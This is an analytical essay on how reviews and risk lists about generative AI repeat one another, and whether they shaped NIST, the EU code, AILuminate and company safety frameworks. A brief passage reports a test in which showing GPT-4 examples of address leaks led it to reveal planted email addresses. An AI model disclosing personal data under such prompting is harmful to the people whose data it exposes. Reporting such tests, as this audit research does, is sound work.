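When researchers pool results statistically, entering one study several times makes the combined sample look larger and the margin of error smaller, as Bracchiglione, Meza and colleagues (2025) explain in *Impact of matrix-construction assumptions on quantitative overlap assessment in overviews*. Reviews of ethical concerns rarely pool numbers, but counting how many reviews mention privacy can also count one source several times. A physician's letter about privacy concerns can add five to the count if five reviews include it.

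The usual measure of overlap is the corrected covered area. *Operative Versus Non-Operative Management for Pancreatic Trauma*, an umbrella review in surgery, gives the formula as:

corrected covered area = (N − r) / (rc − r)

Here c is the number of reviews, r is the number of distinct studies in them, and N is the number of inclusions, which counts a study again each time another review includes it. Each distinct study appears at least once, so N − r is the number of repeats. If every review included every study, there would be rc inclusions, so the maximum number of repeats is rc − r. The result is 0% when no two reviews share a study and 100% when all of them include the same studies.

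Suppose four reviews include 50 studies each, for a total of 200 inclusions. If only 160 of the studies are distinct, 40 inclusions are repeats. If every review had included all 160 studies, there would have been 480 repeats (160 × 4 − 160). The corrected covered area is therefore 40/480, or 8.3%.

Overlap is usually considered slight below 5%, moderate from 5% to 10%, high from 10% to 15% and very high above 15%. The overlap in the invented case is moderate. Bracchiglione and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary, since nobody has tested how much a given level of overlap distorts a conclusion.

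The percentage is also easy to misread. In the invented case, 40 of the 200 inclusions (20%) are repeats, but the corrected covered area is only 8.3%. That same 8.3% can describe quite different patterns of overlap. The repeats could come from 40 studies that each appear in two reviews, or from 13 studies that appear in all four reviews and one that appears in two. In the second pattern, a concern found only in those 13 studies would seem to have 52 sources.

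A low overall overlap figure can hide groups of very similar reviews. *Interventions to reduce cognitive decline post-stroke* covers 69 reviews, which include 747 distinct studies a total of 1,191 times. The corrected covered area, a measure of overlap across all the reviews, is only 0.87%. Yet 37% of the inclusions were repeats, and 102 pairs of reviews had very high overlap. Researchers therefore need to measure overlap between pairs of reviews as well as across the whole set.

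Dates cause a further problem, which matters a good deal for research on ChatGPT. A review can't include a study that came out after its search. Suppose two of the four invented reviews closed their searches before 60 of the 160 studies appeared. Removing these 120 impossible inclusions from the denominator gives 40/360, or 11.1%, which changes the overlap from moderate to high. A calculation that ignored dates could easily understate the overlap between reviews from early 2023 and later ones.

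Bracchiglione and colleagues tested several choices of this kind on seven umbrella reviews of medical treatments, running the calculation 16 ways for each. The lowest and highest overall results differed by 1.2 percentage points for one umbrella review and 13.5 for another. Of 193 umbrella reviews from early 2023, 85 (44%) did not mention overlap, and only 38 used the corrected covered area.

### Two umbrella reviews in healthcare

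Yarar and colleagues could not calculate how much the studies in their 42 reviews of language models in healthcare overlapped, because some reviews stated how many studies they included but cited only some of them, mixed in with background references. Three reviews gave no number. Yarar and colleagues checked by hand the reviews that clearly identified their studies, and each of those studies seemed to appear in only one review.

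This is weak evidence against the simplest form of recycling, in which each new review repackages the same few papers. It is weak because the badly reported reviews may share more studies than the well reported ones. Some overlap seems likely from the subjects alone, since five of the 42 reviews concern plastic surgery and three concern neurosurgery. Two of the neurosurgery reviews are about ChatGPT, both used PubMed and Embase, and their searches ended six weeks apart in the summer of 2023, so their 22 and 13 sources probably overlap.

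Yarar and colleagues also graded the reviews with AMSTAR-2, a standard 16-question checklist of review methods. They rated 40 of the 42 critically low, the worst grade, and the other two low. Only six reviews had a protocol, a plan written in advance that lets readers check whether the reviewers changed their rules after seeing the results. Six assessed the risk of bias in their sources, and one justified its exclusions.

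These grades concern methods, so a review with a very poor grade can still list real dangers. The checklist is also meant for reviews of medical treatments, so it may be too strict for reviews of ethical arguments. But without a protocol or a full list of sources, a reader can't tell whether the reviewers chose their material fairly.

The umbrella review has reporting problems of its own. Its text gives 9 reviews from 2023 and 27 from 2024, but its table lists 7 and 28. Some table headings refer to 39 reviews, although the tables list 42. Those headings probably date from before the team updated its search in February 2026. None of these errors changes the general picture.

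An earlier umbrella review, *Impact of large language model (ChatGPT) in healthcare*, used the same checklist and reached a milder verdict.

| | *Impact of large language model (ChatGPT) in healthcare* | Yarar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Last search | February 2024 | February 2026 |
| Reviews included | 17 | 42 |
| Reviews from 2023 | 13 | 9 by the text, 7 by the table |
| Grades | 5 moderate, 12 low | 2 low, 40 critically low |
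| Study overlap | No calculation | Calculation impossible |

Eight reviews appear in both collections, including those by Sallam and Garg. Yarar and colleagues rated all eight critically low, at least one step below the ratings of the earlier team, which rated nothing below low. Agreement among the members of Yarar's team was very high, but that doesn't guarantee that another team will agree with them.

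Overlap is usually calculated between ordinary reviews, but the same calculation works for the two umbrella reviews. Together they have 59 inclusions and 51 distinct reviews, so eight reviews appear in both. The corrected covered area is therefore 8/51, or 15.7%, which is very high by the usual thresholds. It rises to 18.2% without the seven reviews dated 2025, which a search in February 2024 could not have found. An author who cites both umbrella reviews for the same concern is citing some of the same evidence twice.

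Broad categories also help explain the near-unanimity of the 42 reviews. In Yarar and colleagues' table, 41 of them raised legal, ethical or safety concerns, a theme that includes privacy, liability, consent and academic integrity. Only nine discussed getting people's consent to collect their data, and seven mentioned financial or environmental costs.

### Reviews that count other reviews

The corrected covered area also does not measure repetition within the sources themselves. According to the table of methods in *Impact of large language model (ChatGPT) in healthcare*, Sallam and Garg both included other reviews and editorials among their sources. One review of ChatGPT in medical research, using a January 2023 search, had six sources: two literature reviews, a case study, an editorial, a perspective piece and one item of no specific type.

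Two reviews can have a corrected covered area of zero, meaning that they share no included sources, and still draw on the same experiment. This happens, for example, when they include different editorials that both rely on that experiment. Complete reference lists would have let Yarar and colleagues calculate the overlap, but a low figure would not have ruled out a common origin.

Extra layers of review also make individual numbers harder to check. Yarar and colleagues repeat one review's estimate that 40% of hospital discharge summaries written by AI contain hallucinations. They rated that review critically low, and it does not report how many studies it covered. To find out which model produced the summaries, or how many summaries there were, a reader has to follow the citations down at least two levels.

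A more recent review offers a limited check on whether the same concerns come up in different material. Fareed, Fatima and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare*, screened 316 records and kept 27 studies. Bias and fairness was the most common subject, with seven studies (26%), while privacy and security had three. Several of the studies examined Claude, Bard or LLaMA, which companies released after Sallam closed the search for the 2023 review, so recounting Sallam's sources cannot fully explain why bias came first. Fareed and colleagues may still have learned from older reviews to look for bias.

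Fareed and colleagues criticize earlier reviews for inconsistent methods, narrow subjects and reliance on preprints. Their own review is among the 42 that Yarar and colleagues graded, and it also received the lowest rating.

### Reviews and risk lists as raw material

Hagendorff, who complained that the literature on generative AI repeats itself, used reviews to fill gaps in the scoping review's sample. Most of the 179 documents came from keyword searches. Another 17 came from reference lists and newly published work, and for these Hagendorff accepted only overviews, reviews and taxonomies. The keyword searches may have found reviews too, so 17 is probably the minimum number of reviews in the sample.

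Restricting the follow-up to reviews saves labor, because a single review can reveal many missing issues. Hagendorff checked only the titles in the reference lists, since reading all the abstracts would have taken too much work. But the sample may contain both an original paper and a review that summarizes it, and the same argument then counts twice toward a topic's rank. Also, a concern that first appeared in a new experiment could enter at this stage only if a review had already covered it.

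However, seventeen documents can't have determined the whole ranking. Hagendorff also built the categories from the texts rather than from an existing list, and continued until further papers added no new issues. The headings are therefore less likely to have come from one earlier review, although authors who had already copied the same headings would still bring them into the sample.

The AI Risk Repository reused a list much more directly. Slattery and colleagues built their scheme of harms by revising the 2022 version of the DeepMind list. They said they chose it because it had many citations and broad coverage, and because its authors had already revised it over several publications.

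They chose Yampolskiy's 2016 classification in much the same way, as the starting point for their other scheme, which classifies the causes of risks. It was simple and comprehensive, defined its terms well, and had 116 citations at the time, the fifth-highest total among the documents they had found.

Citation totals therefore influenced which categories a later team used to organize 1,725 risks. This is good evidence that attention to a paper can give it influence over what counts as a type of risk. But both templates predate ChatGPT, so this influence came from the earlier literature, not the fast reviews of 2023.

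Slattery and colleagues explain that starting from an existing scheme is quicker than building one from hundreds of separate risks. They also acknowledge that the scheme becomes a "lens" and may separate a risk from what its original authors meant. To limit this, they recorded each risk as its authors presented it and classified it by that wording. They also excluded documents that only cited or discussed other people's frameworks. Without that rule, ten summaries of the DeepMind list could have entered the database as ten new lists.

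Slattery and colleagues started from a template but still made room for unfamiliar risks. Nine of their 24 final categories cover the kinds of risk that they say most often failed to fit the original list, such as attacks on AI systems and failures of governance. One of the nine, the welfare of AI systems, appears in only two of the 74 documents, and its inclusion suggests that the team was not merely trying to preserve the older list.

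The template may have had more effect on where the boundaries fall. Cheating by students was the clearest new concern of 2023, but it has no category of its own in the Repository. Slattery and colleagues give plagiarism in education as an example under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, along with blackmail and impersonation. The Repository's categories therefore can't be used to count the lists that include cheating, because a list that includes only scams is marked the same way.

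The way documents entered the Repository could also favor well-known lists. Keyword searches supplied 21 of the 74, and another 13 came from following citations. The remaining 40 were suggestions, some from people whose own lists were already in the collection. A list unknown to the people making suggestions was less likely to be included. However, Slattery and colleagues applied their criteria to the suggestions and accepted only 31 of the 122 they received after the first round.

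### Surveys written with language models

Three of the teams behind the 17 early ChatGPT reviews in *Impact of large language model (ChatGPT) in healthcare* acknowledged using the chatbot in their work. Garg's team used it to analyze records and write the manuscript, and another team used it for paraphrasing and writing. The third team had it perform the tasks of a systematic review and compared its work with that of human researchers. They found substantial agreement in extracting most kinds of information, but concluded that the method was inefficient for experienced reviewers.

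Two years later, computer scientists were complaining about a flood of machine-written surveys, their usual term for reviews. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, compare it to a cyberattack that overwhelms a website with traffic. They collected 10,063 computer-science papers posted between 2020 and 2024 on arXiv, a large preprint server, whose titles included words such as "survey" or "review". The number posted each year rose throughout the period, and the growth accelerated around 2022 and 2023. Average scores from a program that detects AI writing also rose, as did the number of people who posted more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators.

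Lin and colleagues found that many suspect surveys copied existing classifications, sometimes from Wikipedia. Surveys of one type of image-recognition model, for example, all divided the subject into much the same sections. More than five reviews of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, appeared in about a month.

Lin and colleagues also compared the references of ten recent surveys on one topic and found that any two shared about 60% to 70%. For two lists of equal length, that gives a corrected covered area of 43% to 54%, far above the threshold for very high overlap. The comparison with that threshold is rough because reference lists include background reading as well as the studies under review. Careful human authors writing about a narrow topic would also cite many of the same papers, and Lin and colleagues report no comparable figure for surveys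 from before ChatGPT. They say the result is not definitive.

Their paper argues for a policy, and some of its warnings are predictions. One is that machine-written surveys might begin to cite each other and draw attention away from better work, but the paper does not measure whether this has happened.

The same process could affect lists of AI's risks. A language model trained on thousands of papers on AI ethics will probably suggest bias, privacy and misuse when asked for headings. Several authors could then publish nearly identical lists without having read the same review, or any review. No one seems to have tested this by comparing the risks listed in machine-written and human-written surveys of AI ethics. Even if it happens, it can't explain much about the reviews of 2023, when the share of machine-written surveys was still fairly small.

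### The restriction on computer-science reviews

On October 31, 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer-science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library. arXiv said that language models had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially papers without new research results. 404 Media reported that the section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and that arXiv described the change mainly as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

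The announcement included no data on how many reviews were machine-written. Elazar and Antoniak (2026) provided some in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* by running two detectors on the titles and abstracts of papers on the server. Alpha estimates the share of machine-written text in a whole group of papers from the adjectives they use. Pangram, a commercial program, classifies each paper separately.

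| Computer-science papers | Detector | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews and position papers | Alpha | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Other papers | Alpha | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Reviews and position papers | Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers | Pangram | 2.7% | 23.3% |

Both detectors found more machine writing in reviews than in other papers, and a steep rise in each group. The exact levels are much less certain. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Alpha on papers from 2020 to 2022, it flagged 13.1% of reviews and 1.9% of other papers, although ChatGPT was not available for most of that time. They adjusted its later estimates for these errors. Pangram flagged none of the older papers.

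A chatbot can also write a paper's abstract but not the rest. Elazar and Antoniak obtained the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts Pangram had flagged, and the program flagged only 58% of the full texts. It flagged 51% of the reviews and 59% of the other papers, so review authors may have been somewhat more likely to use a language model for the abstract alone. Neither detector can distinguish a paper written by a language model from one whose author used a model to correct the English.

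Elazar and Antoniak doubt that the restriction will achieve much, because reviews are a small share of computer science papers. They estimate that the server had 4,783 machine-written reviews and 26,801 other machine-written papers, so a rule against reviews leaves most machine-written papers unaffected. But their data cover only papers that moderators let through. If moderators had already been rejecting many poor reviews, those reviews took up their time without appearing in the estimate. The server may also want fewer low-value reviews, whether people or machines wrote them.

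The rule affects research on AI's risks more than most of computer science. Elazar and Antoniak classified 49% of papers in the Computers and Society category as reviews or position papers, compared with 2% in computer vision. Safety research had the highest share of any topic, at 60%, and education had 34%. Machine writing was only moderately common in these two topics, at about 16% of papers in each.

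Risk lists often appear first as preprints. Slattery and colleagues count 26 preprints among their 74 documents, more than any other type of publication. If moderators class a new list as a review or position paper, a journal or conference must now accept it before its authors can post it in the computer-science section. The rule would not have kept out the reviews by Sallam and Lo, which had passed peer review at journals, but it might well have delayed the DeepMind list, which first appeared as a preprint.

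## Whether the list reached policy and safety testing

Many of the risk categories in the 2023 reviews also appear in what governments, standards bodies and testing organizations wrote afterward, as would be expected if the reviews influenced policy. Citations would be stronger evidence, but a US government guide to generative AI and an industry safety benchmark cite none of the best-known 2023 reviews. The government guide instead cites both versions of the DeepMind list. The safety policies of leading AI companies mostly concern different dangers.

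### Four documents and their categories

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, issued it that July under an executive order from President Biden, as a generative AI supplement to its voluntary guide to managing AI risks.

The European Commission released a code of practice for general-purpose AI on July 10, 2025. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the code is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led its drafting gave OpenAI's o3 as an example in a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*. The chapter names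 four risks that every signatory must assess.

The third document, the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues, covers eight risks. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel.

The fourth is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the nonprofit MLCommons built it with volunteers from companies, universities and civil society. The benchmark tests chatbots for 12 hazards.

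The table compares these categories with the main concerns of five reviews from 2023: Sallam, Lo, Dwivedi and colleagues, Nah and colleagues, and Stahl and Eke. A category counts as a match if at least one review has a similar concern. Cyberattacks, scams and manipulation count as matches for "misuse" in the reviews, but weapons don't because none of the five lists them as a main concern.

| Document | Categories similar to concerns in the 2023 reviews | Other categories |
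|---|---|---|
| NIST | False answers; privacy; environmental harm; bias; unreliable information; information security; intellectual property | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; violent or hateful content; unhealthy reliance on AI or aversion to it; obscene or abusive content; faults in suppliers' components |
| EU code, safety chapter | Cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control |
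| *International AI Safety Report* | AI-generated content and crime; manipulation; cyberattacks; reliability; jobs; human autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; loss of control |
| AILuminate | Nonviolent crimes, including fraud and hacking; intellectual property; privacy; unqualified expert advice | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; weapons of mass destruction; defamation; hate; sexual content |

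By this generous standard, 19 of the 36 categories match. But only one of the four documents has a category for bias, the one concern that Sallam, Lo, Dwivedi and colleagues, and Stahl and Eke all shared. Two documents have a category for privacy, and all four have one for weapons of mass destruction.

When Bengio and colleagues narrowed their scope in 2026, they dropped bias, copyright, privacy and environmental harm. They wanted to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations scientific panel, which published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*. Companies that sign the EU code must still consider risks to fundamental rights, so discrimination and privacy can come up even though they aren't among the code's four named risks.

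NIST said it would include only risks with existing evidence and leave out speculative ones about future systems. That rule doesn't fully explain why weapons are on its list. NIST reports research in which language models were little more help than a search engine in planning a biological attack, and acknowledges that some of the abilities it describes "lie beyond the reach of existing GAI tools". It may have kept weapons on the list because the possible harm is so large, or because national security is a priority for any government.

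### What the documents cite

A shared category can have many origins, so reference lists are a more direct test of influence. NIST's reference list has about 100 entries, none of them by Sallam, Lo, Ray, Dwivedi, Nah, or Stahl and Eke. Weidinger is the lead author of three: the 2021 and 2022 versions of the DeepMind list and a 2023 paper on safety testing. The only other researcher with as many entries as lead author is Carlini, who studies how models leak their training data. NIST links to the 2021 version of the DeepMind list when discussing false answers, and to the 2022 version when discussing privacy and intellectual property.

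The categories fit this pattern too. If NIST had copied a list, it would probably have copied some of the list's peculiarities. NIST has categories for environmental harm and excessive trust in chatbots, which are both on the DeepMind list but are not main concerns in Lo, Dwivedi and colleagues, or Nah and colleagues. It has no category for cheating by students, the clearest new concern of 2023, and its definitions come closest with the word "plagiarism" under intellectual property. Environmental harm is weaker evidence than excessive trust or student cheating, since Stahl and Eke also put it near the top.

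NIST cites recent work, including two 2023 surveys of hallucination and OpenAI's own account of the dangers of GPT-4. Reviews of a single technical problem could evidently reach a government agency within a year or so, but NIST did not cite the broad ethics reviews by name.

The reviews may have reached policy in ways that citations don't record. NIST consulted a public working group and collected public comments, and some of those people had probably read Sallam or Dwivedi. An official can also come to think of "bias, privacy and misinformation" as the usual three problems without remembering where the phrase came from. The editorial by Nah and colleagues has four recorded citations in policy documents, but none of them can be from NIST's volume.

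In the AILuminate paper, Ghosh and colleagues cite none of the six reviews and neither version of the DeepMind list. For the dangers of AI in general, they cite the 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues, among others. The only general classification of harms that both they and NIST cite is one that Shelby and colleagues posted in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. However, Ghosh and colleagues refer readers to a separate document for how their hazards relate to earlier classifications, so a list's omission from the paper is only weak evidence that the working group ignored it.

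Two reference lists are a small sample, but both include work from before ChatGPT. People can also carry categories from one document to another, which partly explains why such documents agree. Shalaleh Rismani, one of Shelby's co-authors, was a core writer of the 2026 safety report. The safety report's writing group also included Rishi Bommasani, the lead author of the 2021 report on foundation models, and Usman Gohar, who co-wrote the AILuminate paper and a 2026 classification of risks by the audit firm Eticas.

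### What one question and one answer can show

AILuminate is the only one of the four documents that produces a score, and its method largely determines what it can cover. The official test for each language has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. Some are direct requests for something dangerous, and others include a simple excuse, such as the user claiming to be a safety researcher. The chatbot answers each prompt once, and a group of language models then checks whether the answer breaks the rules for any hazard.

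The grade depends on a ratio:

relative ratio = share of the chatbot's answers that break the rules / the same share for a reference system

Most grades depend on the ratio of a chatbot's share of rule-breaking answers to that of a reference system, which is the weaker of the two best-scoring small models with openly available parameters. A ratio of 0.5 or less is "Very Good", one above 0.5 and up to 1.5 is "Good", and one of 3 or more is "Poor". If the reference system breaks the rules in 4% of its answers, a chatbot that breaks them in 2% is graded "Very Good" and one that breaks them in 12% is graded "Poor". "Excellent" requires a share of 0.1% or less, regardless of the reference system's share.

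Some harms don't show up in a single answer. If a chatbot wrote a thousand stories in which every nurse was a woman, that would be evidence of prejudice, though one such story wouldn't be. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says the benchmark leaves out bias because testing for it needs a longer context or repeated interactions. Ghosh and colleagues describe early work on a test for bias. Researchers would give a chatbot two prompts that differ only in gender, for example about a girl and a boy who want to learn ballet, and compare how positive the answers are. Ghosh and colleagues class environmental impact as "untestable".

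The benchmark also hardly measures incorrect information, the most common concern in Sallam's review. For medical, legal, financial and election advice, the judges check only whether the answer gives advice and whether it has a disclaimer, not whether it is true. A chatbot could recommend the wrong drug and still pass by telling the user to consult a doctor.

The test's purpose also limited what it covered. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson of MLCommons described the subject as "AI product safety", meaning near-term hazards to users or from users. That excludes job losses and systems that escape human control. These limits are sensible for a first version, and Ghosh and colleagues state them openly. But a company can't improve its grade by reducing bias, regardless of how many reviews rank bias first.

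### The second list

AI companies list risks of their own in frontier safety frameworks, which describe how a company will manage risks as its models become more capable. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. These frameworks typically name a dangerous ability, define an alarming level of it, and commit the company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches that level.

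| Company and policy | Severe misuse | AI research and loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | AI that automates AI research |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | AI that speeds up AI research; AI that undermines human control |

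The table gives the main categories in the 2025 versions of the three companies' policies. None of the policies has a category for bias, privacy, copyright or plagiarism. The table has almost nothing in common with the reviews by Sallam and Lo except cyberattacks and manipulation.

The EU code brings this second list close to regulation. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to creating, implementing and updating a framework of this kind, according to the text in *AI Act Documents*. The four risks the code names are almost the same as those in Google DeepMind's policy.

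The standard list can still be canonical even though company policies on catastrophic dangers use a second list. Only general risk lists are evidence of whether it is canonical, and those policies aren't general. A company may deal with privacy in its data policies and with bias when it trains its models. The second list is also no newer than the first, since loss of control was already common on risk lists before 2023.

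The company policies suggest that institutions don't all act on one fixed list of risks. People who write for physicians, people who sell chatbots and people who worry about catastrophes have chosen different risks for different purposes. The second list has also changed. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its framework, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

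### A map of governance documents

A handful of prominent documents can't represent policy as a whole. Researchers at MIT and CSET have tried to cover much more of it using AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on more than 950 documents. The update announced in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) covers over 1,000, from the archive as it stood on March 23, 2026.

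The researchers had a language model rate how well each document covers each category in the AI Risk Repository. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports these as the highest and lowest by number of documents:

| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them | Welfare and rights of AI systems |
| Failures of governance | Risks from several AI systems interacting |
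| Lack of capability or robustness | Loss of economic and cultural value of human work |
| Loss of privacy | Concentration of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Privacy is where one would expect from the 2023 reviews. Unfair discrimination and false information are in neither column, though both should be near the top if the reviews had set lawmakers' priorities. Attacks on AI systems and lack of robustness are near the top instead, and engineers worry about these more than ethicists do.

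The ranking is rough. Most of the documents are American and in English, and most of those are federal. Many are proposals, so a bill that never passed can count as much as a law. The language model tends to count general talk about governance as coverage, which makes the result for "failures of governance" especially doubtful. An earlier page of the project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned readers not to rely on that result because the model had applied the category incorrectly. According to CSET, the team's pilot compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. A fuller check was still under way in 2026.

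The method also can't show whether the 2023 reviews influenced American policy documents, though its map is useful for learning what those documents are about. The Repository's categories derive from the DeepMind list, and the model sorts every document into them. A privacy bill written by someone who had never heard of either list would still count as covering a DeepMind category.

### Existing law as another explanation

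The MIT researchers suggest that coverage of a topic may depend on how mature it is, whether technical or legal frameworks exist for it, and how directly it fits established regulatory concepts. Privacy meets all three conditions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 2018, and in the United States the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, sex or religion, among other things. Officials who write rules for AI have to consider such laws whether or not scholars have reviewed the ethics of ChatGPT.

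NIST's wording has traces of this. Its discussion of privacy links to a 2016 White House circular for the principles it relies on. Its discussion of bias refers to "protected classes", a term from anti-discrimination law, and its discussion of intellectual property begins with fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. At least seven of AILuminate's 12 hazards, including defamation, privacy and nonviolent crimes, are also named after crimes or wrongs for which people can sue.

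Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, show how a legal duty can secure a risk's place on lists. Their firm, Eticas, audits AI systems for clients. They matched one risk, leaks of personal information, to seven outside frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, NIST's volume and the MIT repository. One of the seven is a technical vocabulary that connects the risk to European data-protection law. A single audit can therefore provide evidence for several sets of rules.

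Leaks are also easy to measure. Galdon Clavell and colleagues used published results for a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Researchers had put email addresses into the model's input and counted how often it revealed them. It never revealed them when they simply asked, but it did 51% of the time after they showed it one example of a model giving away an address, and 84% after three examples. The firm's scheme gives this an E, the lowest grade. The figures are far too old to describe the models of 2026, but they illustrate why auditors like a category where a law requires protection and a test can measure it.

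Seven frameworks that include the same risk are not independent judgments. One of them, AIR 2024, takes its 314 types of risk from government regulations and company policies. When scholars compile lists from laws and auditors then match those lists to laws, a legal requirement can look like a consensus among researchers.

Earlier law explains the coverage of privacy better than the coverage of bias. Discrimination has been illegal in the United States for decades, yet it isn't among the five most covered risks in a mostly American archive. Environmental law is also well established, but environmental harm is among the five least covered. Legislators may think existing statutes already deal with these problems, or may not connect them with AI. Earlier law also doesn't explain why the EU code includes loss of control, since hardly any earlier law deals with it.

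Student cheating is the best test of the reviews' own influence because no older risk list included it. None of the four documents has a category for it, but this is weaker evidence against the reviews' influence than it seems. Schools and universities set the rules on cheating, so any influence on this issue would show up in their policies rather than in a standards agency's.

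## What the standard list left out, and whether the reviews caused it

The 2023 lists included student cheating, but few general risk lists mention the welfare of AI systems, the dangers of many AI systems interacting, or the pressure on developers to beat their rivals. Some critics say the debate about AI neglects workers and poor countries, while others say it neglects the loss of human control. Both complaints apply more to the reviews in medicine and education than to general lists. Nobody appears to have tested whether the 2023 reviews caused any of these gaps, and the nearest evidence gives little reason to think they did.

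### Rarely covered risks

The AI Risk Repository has the best figures on what risk lists leave out. Its 2024 version drew on 43 documents, and MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced the results. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of them and loss of privacy in 61%. Competitive dynamics, meaning races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems, appeared in only 12%. AI welfare, the possibility that people mistreat AI systems that can suffer, appeared in 2%.

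These percentages fit a total of 41 lists better than 43, presumably because two of the documents contained no usable risks. Out of 41, five lists mentioned competition and one mentioned AI welfare. In the 2026 version, Slattery and colleagues found AI welfare in 3% of documents, or two lists, so one extra list accounts for the rise. Multi-agent risks, such as collusion between AI systems or a failure that spreads from one to the next, appeared in 7%. The 2024 version had no category for them, so there is no earlier figure.

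A typical list omits most risks. In both versions, the average list covered about a third of the categories (34% of 23 in 2024 and 8 of 24 in 2026). If all categories were equally common, each would appear in about a third of the lists. Discrimination and privacy appear in well over a third, while competition, multi-agent risks and AI welfare appear in far fewer.

The lists also concentrate on AI systems already in use. Slattery and colleagues classified 62% of the risks they collected as arising after release and 13% as arising before it. The rest covered both stages or did not specify one. The researchers warn that too much attention to released systems could hide dangers in development.

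None of the database's 24 risk categories covers harm to animals, so it can't be used to count such harm. Hagendorff identifies the same gap in the literature on generative AI, which considered effects only on people. For example, if a chatbot helped a farmer keep more hens in a smaller shed, the harm to the hens would not fit any category on a list of this kind.

Hagendorff also found little about multimodal models, which combine text with images or sound, or about agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser. Most papers concerned language models and image generators, the products people could easily use at the time. The gap may therefore have more to do with when the papers were written than with what researchers considered important.

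The last gap Hagendorff identifies is benefits, which the literature mentions far less than harms. Risk lists leave out benefits by design, but the best-known reviews of 2023 did discuss them. Dwivedi and colleagues covered opportunities in many industries, and Stahl and Eke scored good effects as well as bad ones. Those reviews are very unlikely to have led later authors to discuss only harm.

### Two opposed complaints

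Some critics say that speculation about future catastrophes takes attention away from people whom AI already harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites as an example a 2023 article by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, a co-author of the "stochastic parrots" paper. These critics also say that talk of human extinction suits technology companies. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

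Other critics focus on governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots as human, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented social, political, economic and environmental harms.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the debate about extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do to poorer countries. Its example is misinformation campaigns in Kenya, which took place before large language models were available. It also reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords wanted policymakers to concentrate on more immediate dangers, such as cyberattacks, sexual abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The committee's examples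 did not include bias or privacy, so "immediate harms" can mean something quite different from the standard list.

The opposite complaint is that people pay too little attention to the risk of losing control of AI. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Big bang, low bar* replies to the *Nature* editorial. Its title suggests the argument that a possible catastrophe deserves attention on less evidence than a minor harm does.

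Both sides mostly complain about newspapers, governments and each other, and in these sources neither blames the reviews by Sallam, Lo, or Dwivedi and colleagues. The first complaint, that stories about superintelligence distract from current problems, is also older than those reviews. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in August 2022, already had this worry. One said that such scenarios are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make them the greatest risk.

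### The complaints and the lists

The general lists give little support to either complaint if we look only at their broad headings. In the 2024 version of the Repository, 76% of documents covered the safety and failures of AI systems, and 73% covered social, economic and environmental harm. These were the two most common of the seven domains, ahead of discrimination and toxic content (71%) and privacy and security (68%), and both were above 75% by 2026.

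However, the headings are very broad. The safety domain includes ordinary unreliability, which 59% of the 2024 lists mentioned, so a list can count as covering safety without mentioning loss of control. Of the 72 lists that Slattery and colleagues could classify in 2026, 35 (49%) included a narrower category, AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. That category is less common than discrimination but well above the average category, so the complaint that general lists neglect loss of control is hard to defend.

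The complaint about labor and power is harder to judge because the social and economic domain covers electricity use and weak regulation as well as jobs, inequality and the concentration of power. A list that mentioned only the carbon emissions of data centers would count toward the 73%.

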